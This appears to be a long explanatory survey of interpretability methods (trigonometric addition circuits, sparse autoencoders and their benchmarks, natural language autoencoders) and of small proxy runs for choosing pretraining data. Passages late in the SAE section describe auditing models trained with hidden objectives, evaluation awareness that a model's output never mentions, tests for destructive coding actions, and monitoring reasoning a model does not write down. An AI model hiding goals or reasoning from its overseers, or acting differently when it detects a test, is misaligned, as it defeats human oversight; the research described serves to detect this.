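Large language models are not trained only to add, so they might have learnt a quite different method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three pretrained models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use a version of the Clock. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for overall size. In the model they traced in most detail, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, and later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, a helix with 9 parameters fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

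The main evidence for the other two models is that they also contain a helix for the sum. This supports the broader finding that models add with periodic features, but it is weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm, because the Pizza algorithm also produces a circular representation of the sum.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computed 6 + 8 = 14, then converted 14 to February. It did this even though months and weekdays look like a better match for modular addition, since language models arrange them in circles, as the previous section described. Adding on the circle of months would have given February directly, without the intermediate 14.

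They showed this with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one prompt into another and checks how the output changes. Copying the relevant part of the activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt tended to make the model answer 14. Prompts with sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching from them made the model give different numbers, which could not happen if the copied activations only encoded a position on a circle of 12 months. When the model named the wrong month, patching still revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

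The model still used sines and cosines, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 4, 14 and 24, so it represents the last digit. Switching off just 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent.

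Llama uses trigonometry, as the toy network did, but a prediction based on the toy task would have given the wrong period and missed the step that converts the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how Llama does this conversion, and they don't assume that other models use the same mechanism.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested how much such shapes reveal about a computation. They studied addition and multiplication of numbers up to 99 in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark reported the helix. For each quantity, such as a carried digit, they asked four questions:

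- Can a simple linear method read the quantity from the activations?
- Do the activations form a definite shape?
- Does the shape remain after removing related quantities, or does it come from one of them?
- Does the model's output change when the researchers disrupt the shape?

The answer to the first question was yes in 89 per cent of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity they tried. They could test where the shape came from in 1,330 cases, and in 81 per cent of those it came from a related quantity. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

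In 23 × 17 = 391, for instance, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21. The activations for the last digit form a clear shape, but that shape comes from the representation of 21. Kumar and colleagues expected this, because the smaller product completely determines the last digit. Their count is conservative, since a case had to pass every threshold, and 46 out of 1,330 is not the share of shapes that models use. Disrupting inherited shapes changed the output about as often as disrupting the others (42 and 41 per cent). The results show that finding a helix or circle for a quantity is poor evidence that the model computes with that quantity. Most of the shapes were more complicated than a plain helix, with a radius that changed with the number.

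### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether the methods for finding circuits work on large models, which is a separate question from whether the same circuits recur. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, turns knowledge of the answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter about a quarter of the time, as guessing would, compared with 68 per cent for the largest.

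Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the right letter. Of the 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. Patching in the activations of these 45 recovered most of the model's performance on the six subjects they used.

Some heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The "correct letter" heads, which were the most informative, then attend to that answer's label and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance. They thought those dimensions might encode an item's position in a list.

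Changing the prompt showed that this explanation was only partly right. It still held with different punctuation between the options. When random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so they must also have encoded something specific to the usual letters. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but Chinchilla did poorly on that version, so it is a weak test.

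The methods scaled better than the understanding they produced. They located a small set of components in Chinchilla, which is about 600 times larger than the GPT-2 model used in an earlier circuit study, but the explanation of what those components represent did not cover a modestly changed version of the task. It also left out how Chinchilla retrieves the knowledge needed to answer, and the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

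### When a simplified model stops matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how far to trust simplified copies of parts of a model, such as a three-dimensional summary of a head. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets to predict which kind of bracket must close next. They then reduced the second layer's queries and keys to a few dimensions, as Lieberum and colleagues had done for Chinchilla.

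The simplified version, with only four dimensions, made almost the same predictions as the original model on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, while the simplified version often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original model generalised.

Friedman and colleagues also tried making the second layer attend only to the single best match. This version behaved like the original on new patterns but erred in the opposite direction on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original. Unlike the first simplification, it didn't depend on a sample of training data, so avoiding such a sample doesn't remove the problem. The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete computer code, especially for predictions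 that depended on a precise rule.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, also rely on a simplified copy of the model, in which learned features that are easier to read replace the MLP neurons. The method maps how those features influenced one another on a single prompt. When it was applied to the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59, it showed one path estimating the size of the sum and another computing its last digit. This is closer to Llama's use of a period of 10 than to the toy network's clock.

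Anthropic's researchers checked their explanations by altering features in the original model, which guards against some of the errors that Friedman and colleagues found. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

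## Sparse autoencoders from a one-layer model to production models, 2023–2026

Attribution graphs need features that are easier for people to interpret than neurons. The best-known tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The idea follows from the toy models of superposition. If a layer stores many features in a few dimensions, a wider network may be able to separate them.

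### How an SAE works

An encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Researchers call the entries of *z* latents. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, which it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*zⱼ*|

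The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active latents, so the SAE learns to use few of them for any one token. Later designs control how many latents are active more directly. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. An SAE typically has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the layer has activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, both offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

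| Activations | Latents | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second direction at strength 2: (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.20 |
| First and second directions at strength 1: (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

The SAE decomposes the first input perfectly. For the second, it activates the right latents at half strength, because the two directions partly cancel in the encoder. A better encoder would output (1, 1, 0), with a loss of 0.20. But an extra latent pointing at (0.5, 0.87) could reconstruct this input by itself, with a loss of 0.10. The penalty therefore favours a merged latent for two features that often occur together, even if the model handles them separately. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the latents match the model's own features.

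The SAE learns its latents without labels. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each latent most strongly and describes what they have in common.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a one-layer transformer whose neurons were very hard to interpret. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. SAEs trained on small transformers around that time found much clearer features, such as ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

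It was unclear whether this would work on a large model until *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed eight months later that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The team trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, using scaling laws, fitted relations between compute and loss, to guide the choice of settings. Many of the resulting features were abstract, and some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Turning features up or down could change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Other groups trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on open models.

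The training method had clearly scaled, and so had the finding that many latents are readable. It was less clear how well the descriptions fit the latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomed the result but pointed out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name fits only the strongest activations.

The reconstructions also left out a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction typically made a language model predict text as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers tended to report "loss recovered", which obscured this by comparing the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero. If zeroing a layer raises the loss from 2 to 12 and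 the SAE raises it to 2.2, the SAE has recovered 98 per cent of the loss, but an increase of 0.2 is still large for a good language model. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do accurately, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite poor reconstructions.

### Tests against ordinary probes

Readable features and good reconstructions don't show that an SAE does a job better than a simpler tool. By early 2025 a few studies had found practical uses, such as removing bias from a classifier, but each examined a single example and their baselines varied in rigour. For the bias task, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

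The obvious alternative to an SAE for detecting a property is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. A single SAE latent does nearly the same calculation, but with weights learned without labels. If the SAE has found the concepts the model uses, a classifier built from a few latents should need less data and make fewer basic mistakes than one built from raw activations.

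Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of their results concern Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. They scored every classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

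Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. They used this approach because comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would have favoured SAEs by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options would slightly lower average test performance.

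They expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor, so they tried four kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | How they created it | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | One class made up 5 to 95 per cent of the data | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | They flipped up to half the training labels | No average gain |
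| Changed inputs | 8 tasks, with prompts in another language, for example | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one task with changed inputs, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" after training only on English sentences. One of its eight latents fired on mentions of living rooms, but another fired on materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024. Reading the latents could therefore explain part of the failure, which would not have been possible with a probe on raw activations. Latent descriptions also helped find mislabelled examples and accidental cues in datasets, but simple methods without an SAE found similar problems.

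Kantamneni and colleagues' design favours the baselines in some respects, because they used the layer on which ordinary probes did best and tried five classifiers on raw activations but only one on latents. Their study is still the most thorough test of SAEs for classification. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call its results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post and add that lower reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

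Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts unlike the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which took little compute and performed very well. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

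*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites the steering benchmark AxBench, alongside DeepMind's post, as evidence that SAEs underperform in practical applications. Steering might have suited SAEs better, because they provide millions of candidate directions to add to a model's activations. Golden Gate Claude showed that an SAE can steer a model, but that demonstration didn't compare the SAE with another method.

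### Random networks and random dictionaries

Readable latents turned out to be weaker evidence than they had seemed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers.

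For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and asked a language model to describe them. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged, from a latent's description alone, whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

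The 2023 one-layer study had run a similar check, and its scores clearly separated the trained transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues still saw a gap in the 70-million-parameter model, but it narrowed as the models grew, so the test that had supported SAEs at the smallest scale was much less informative at larger ones.

An SAE can find readable latents in a random network because text already has a sparse structure. Even a random network produces a distinctive pattern of activations for a rare word such as "serendipitous", so an SAE can dedicate a latent to it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. In random networks, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, in early and late layers alike. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect from more abstract features. The SAEs had picked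 up a real effect of training that did not show up in the readability scores.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They first made artificial data whose true features they knew. Each input had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features, and they gave each SAE the correct number of latents and of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, while a TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent, but BatchTopK, a similar design that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The task was therefore solvable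 in principle, but whether an SAE solved it depended on a small difference in design.

They built three restricted SAEs for real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, another kept its encoder directions fixed at random values, and the third could move each decoder direction only a limited distance from its random start. The table shows the scores they highlight.

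| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The other parts of each handicapped SAE are still trained, so none is entirely random. In the third, the directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but this still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The scores show that an SAE can do well on all four measures without learning directions close to the model's own. Because the handicapped SAEs are still partly trained, the scores don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

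### Which benchmark scores to trust

These controls raise doubts about the benchmarks as well as the SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, partly by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column shows how far apart two single-run scores must be to exceed this noise.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
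|---|---|---|
| Classification on 113 tasks, using 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Readability of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Changing a chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing a false cue, using 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one class only, using 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The first measure was the most reliable in the audit, and it uses the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The last two failed more basic checks. When SAEBench switched off 500 latents at a time, both of these scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The trained SAEs scored 0.03 higher on readability than Korznikov and colleagues' handicapped versions. That gap exceeds the noise in the table, so training probably does make latents slightly more readable, although the two studies tested different SAEs.

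The rankings are less reliable. Different measures gave broadly similar rankings of SAEs with very different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for four versions of one design. Only 7 of 34 measures could be used to distinguish those versions with confidence, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. Researchers have mostly improved SAEs through small changes of this kind, so some of the reported progress between 2023 and 2026 may be noise.

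### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The best argument for SAEs is that a probe can detect only what someone has already thought of. Training a probe for deception requires labelled examples of deception. An SAE lists the active latents for any transcript, and an investigator can look through that list for anything unexpected.

Anthropic uses SAEs to characterise safety-relevant behaviour, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool for this in *Circuits Updates*. Investigators usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for important latents that were active. These may point to a broader tendency, such as distress or *evaluation awareness* (a model's recognition that it is being tested). They can then use the latents as probes on other transcripts or build attribution graphs from them. Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate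 groups of relevant latents for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the safety report released with the model.

SAEs are among the few interpretability methods with a practical use on frontier models. This is weaker evidence that they improve results, because the published accounts seldom show what investigators would have found without them. Evaluation awareness also became a prominent case for interpretability in 2025. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda praised Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though his own team had moved away from SAEs.

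Auditing games offer a fairer comparison. In a study that Jermyn summarises, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers who did not know it to investigate the model. Anthropic later wrote that some interpretability tools could help an auditor win this kind of game, but that they worked by leading the auditor to the training data that caused the behaviour. Searching that data by meaning, without any interpretability tools, was also a good baseline.

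Even supporters find SAEs awkward to use. An SAE produces a separate set of latents for each token, so a 500-token answer with 50 active latents per token gives an investigator 25,000 activations to read, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE, which would leave 50 active latents in this example. They tested it on an answer that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. However, the averaged latents were less specific. They identified the right turn from ten candidates 74 per cent of the time, compared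 with 95 per cent for ordinary latents.

### What laboratories use now

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had gone further and moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", as choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on them directly.

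Anthropic has been developing methods that produce words in place of numbered latents. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) keeps the SAE's basic plan of compressing an activation and rebuilding it, but the compressed version is a passage of text. It uses three copies of a language model:

1. The target model, which stays fixed, produces an activation.
2. The verbaliser receives the activation and writes an explanation of it.
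3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to recover the activation.

Reinforcement learning trains the second and third copies together, rewarding them when the recovered activation is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nothing in this training directly rewards explanations for being readable or true, but they found that explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. As with the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues studied, which have a similar objective, good reconstruction doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

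NLAs outperformed other interpretability tools in a direct comparison. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of automated auditors on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that led it to do odd things, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor with an NLA found the motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor with an NLA still usually failed, and Anthropic built the method, the target and the test.

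Anthropic also used NLAs in audits before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16 per cent of the time, although the model's output never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. In real conversations it was under 1 per cent, so the verbaliser probably does not write about tests regardless of its input. NLAs sometimes invent details, and one explanation described phrases that were not in the transcript. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

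Simpler tools have also improved. The J-lens reads concepts from activations with one linear map per layer, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons, and also found that ordinary neurons, which need no dictionary or additional training, helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned open models. The J-lens and ordinary neurons are both alternatives to SAEs for the task on which SAEs had looked strongest.

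In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components, and it had developed SAEs for that purpose. One reason Lindsey gives for the shift is that monitoring unwritten reasoning is increasingly necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

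Compute requirements limit which tools can do this monitoring. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it processes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token, as does a single SAE latent once an investigator has found a useful one.

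## Small training runs as guides to pretraining data, 2023–2026

Testing every candidate dataset at full scale would take too much compute, so developers usually train a small *proxy model* on each one and use the best-performing dataset for the large run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine for data teams at frontier AI companies. The method requires the datasets to rank in the same order at full scale, but the size of the gain can change.

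### DoReMi

The Pile, a public collection of text, combines 22 domains such as web pages, Wikipedia and GitHub code, in proportions that its creators chose by judgement. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the proportions with two small training runs instead:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. At each step, measure how far its loss on each domain exceeds the reference model's, and give more weight to domains where the gap is large.
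3. Average the weights over the whole run, and train the large model on data mixed in those proportions.

The gap in step 2 is the learnability score from RHO loss, averaged over a domain. The program multiplies each domain's weight by *e* to the power of its gap, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If two domains each have a weight of 0.5 and have gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, their new weights are about 0.55 and 0.45.

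DoReMi used two 280-million-parameter training runs to choose a new data mixture, which raised the share of Pile-CC, the main set of web pages, from 11 to 61 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on five tasks than one trained on the original mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small runs used 8 per cent of the large run's compute, so reaching that accuracy took about 46 per cent of the original compute with those runs included.

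A larger proxy produced a worse mixture than the smaller one. The 8-billion-parameter model's average loss was 1.64 with the original mixture, 1.40 with the mixture from the 280-million-parameter proxy, and 1.54 with the mixture from a 1-billion-parameter proxy. Xie and colleagues suspect that their proxy training method works less well in larger models.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested DoReMi and four other ways of setting proportions on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. DoReMi beat a baseline of equal shares in three of the six cases. In the worst case, its perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) was 48.5, compared with 41.6 for equal shares. None of the other four methods beat equal shares in all six cases either. The proxies were as large as the final models, so DoReMi's failures came from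 its rule for setting weights, not from a change of scale. However, the methods were scored on the average over sources, while DoReMi tries to reduce the worst gap on any one source.

In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from 17 of the Pile's domains. In the table, ByDoRe is their method, and RegMix is a method that fits a statistical model to the results of many small runs.

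| Mixture | Average score on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| Proportions set by hand | 45.8 |
| Pile-CC web pages only | 47.8 |
| DoReMi | 47.9 |
| RegMix | 48.2 |
| ByDoRe | 48.5 |

DoReMi still beats the hand-set proportions by about 2 points, but it beats plain web pages by only 0.1 points. Most of its gain here could therefore have come from using more web text, which needs no proxy model. Developers of rival methods ran both retests.

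### DataDecide

A developer who trains a large model on only one dataset never learns whether another would have been better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, compared 25 data recipes by training models on each one at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 3 random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The recipes included well-known web collections, versions without code or Reddit posts, mixtures of two collections, and filters of varying strictness. Models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, except that at sizes below 1 billion parameters, the runs with the second and third seeds stopped early.

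They measured *decision accuracy*, the share of dataset pairs for which the small models pick the right winner:

decision accuracy = (number of pairs with the same winner at both sizes) / (number of pairs)

The winner at the large size is the dataset with the higher average score over three seeds. Suppose there are three datasets, with these invented scores:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model, case 1 | Large model, case 2 |
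|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 53 | 51 |
| B | 39 | 50 | 53 |
| C | 38 | 51 | 50 |

Datasets A, B and C form three pairs. The small model ranks only B and C in the wrong order in case 1, and only A and B in case 2, so its decision accuracy is 67 per cent in both. Guessing would average 50 per cent. A developer who relied on the small model would pick the best dataset in case 1, but one that scores 2 points lower in case 2.

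Ranking 25 pretraining data recipes with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better recipe at 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs, judged by the average of ten multiple-choice tests. About 60 predictions were therefore wrong. Some of these mistakes would matter little, since the recipes in a pair may be almost equally good. For some recipes, the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between random seeds.

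A 150-million-parameter run takes about a fiftieth of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 recipes once at the smaller size takes about half the compute of one large run. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on the small runs. With the same compute, training a larger model partway was as informative as training a smaller one to completion.

### Why scaling laws did no better

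The main alternative is to train several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate. In DataDecide, the standard version first fits a curve for loss against compute *C*, then converts the loss *L* into test accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

*L* = *A*/*C*^α + *E*

accuracy = *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

The remaining letters are constants fitted to the small runs. In principle, the formula has an advantage over ranking at one size because it can predict that a dataset that starts behind will later overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute.

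Errors in the fits probably explain part of why extrapolation did not beat ranking datasets at a single model size. Even the standard version, fitted to every size below 1 billion parameters, gave predictions that were off by 3.1 percentage points on average. Errors of that size can easily reverse the order of two similar datasets. A single-size ranking also gives a poor estimate of the large model's score, but it only needs to get the order right. The trends of different recipes often appeared to cross, though real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise, so a better extrapolation method could still beat single-size ranking.

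### Some tests are much easier to predict

The 80 per cent figure combines tests with very different results. Very small models were enough to rank recipes on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but far more compute was needed for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the researchers used unfinished runs of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

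Predictability depends on how widely the recipes' scores spread compared with the seed noise. Using the DataDecide models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) found a correlation of 0.79 between a test's decision accuracy and its ratio of spread to noise. Neither spread nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy.

Changing how the test is scored can also help. If two small models both fail every programming problem, their accuracy scores can't be used to rank them, but one may still give the correct programs a higher probability than the other does. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by that probability and large models by ordinary accuracy, decision accuracy on two programming tests rose from near chance to about 80 per cent. The change did not help with two mathematics tests.

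### When the learning rate picks the winner

DataDecide used the same training settings for every data recipe at a given model size, but Wang and colleagues point out that developers tune the settings of a large run to the dataset they have chosen. The best dataset is therefore the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning, and a small run with fixed settings may favour a different one.

Researchers trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. They used three random seeds and two similar learning rates, both close to the best. The original DCLM gave lower loss and a higher average score on five tests at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

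A single training step suggests why. Let *L* be the training loss on a dataset, *L*_val the loss on validation text and η the learning rate. The step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η ∇*L*_val · ∇*L* + (η²/2) ∇*L*ᵀ *H* ∇*L*

where *H* is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the dataset's gradient points towards lower validation loss. The second measures how sharply the loss curves along the step, which can cancel some of the improvement. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

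Suppose dataset A has an alignment (∇*L*_val · ∇*L*) of 1.0 and a curvature (∇*L*ᵀ *H* ∇*L*) of 10, while dataset B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 4. The table shows the resulting changes in validation loss, where more negative is better.

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0078 | A |
| 0.06 | −0.0420 | −0.0408 | A |
| 0.08 | −0.0480 | −0.0512 | B |

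At very low rates the curvature barely matters, so the dataset with the better alignment wins.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes that varied in domain mix, filtering and removal of duplicates, and tuned the large models separately for each recipe. The low rate raised the rank correlation between recipe results on the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. With GPT2-Large as the target, three kinds of proxy had correlations below 0.75 at their standard rates and above 0.92 at low ones. Picking only the top recipe or top few from a standard-rate proxy could leave the tuned large model with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

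These correlations aren't directly comparable with decision accuracy, but if scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 means about 78 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90 per cent. By this estimate, the standard-rate proxies were about as good as DataDecide's, although Wang and colleagues mostly ranked datasets by loss, while Magnusson and colleagues mostly ranked them by test accuracy.

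The one-step argument is only a rough guide to a run of thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for very wide networks in which only the last layer learns, but these are still far from transformers. Another risk is that small runs at a low learning rate mainly measure how closely a dataset resembles the validation text. Their validation text came from the Pile, and a team with a poorly chosen validation set could rank datasets consistently but by the wrong quality. The low rate did improve agreement on nearly all the validation domains and tests that Wang and colleagues tried.

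### How small the proxy can be

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Losses from a 57-million-parameter proxy correlated strongly with those from the 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much compute. With a 40-million-parameter proxy, which took 1/370 of the large model's compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was much weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. On some tests, small models' losses ranked the datasets well even when the models' answers were no better than guesses.

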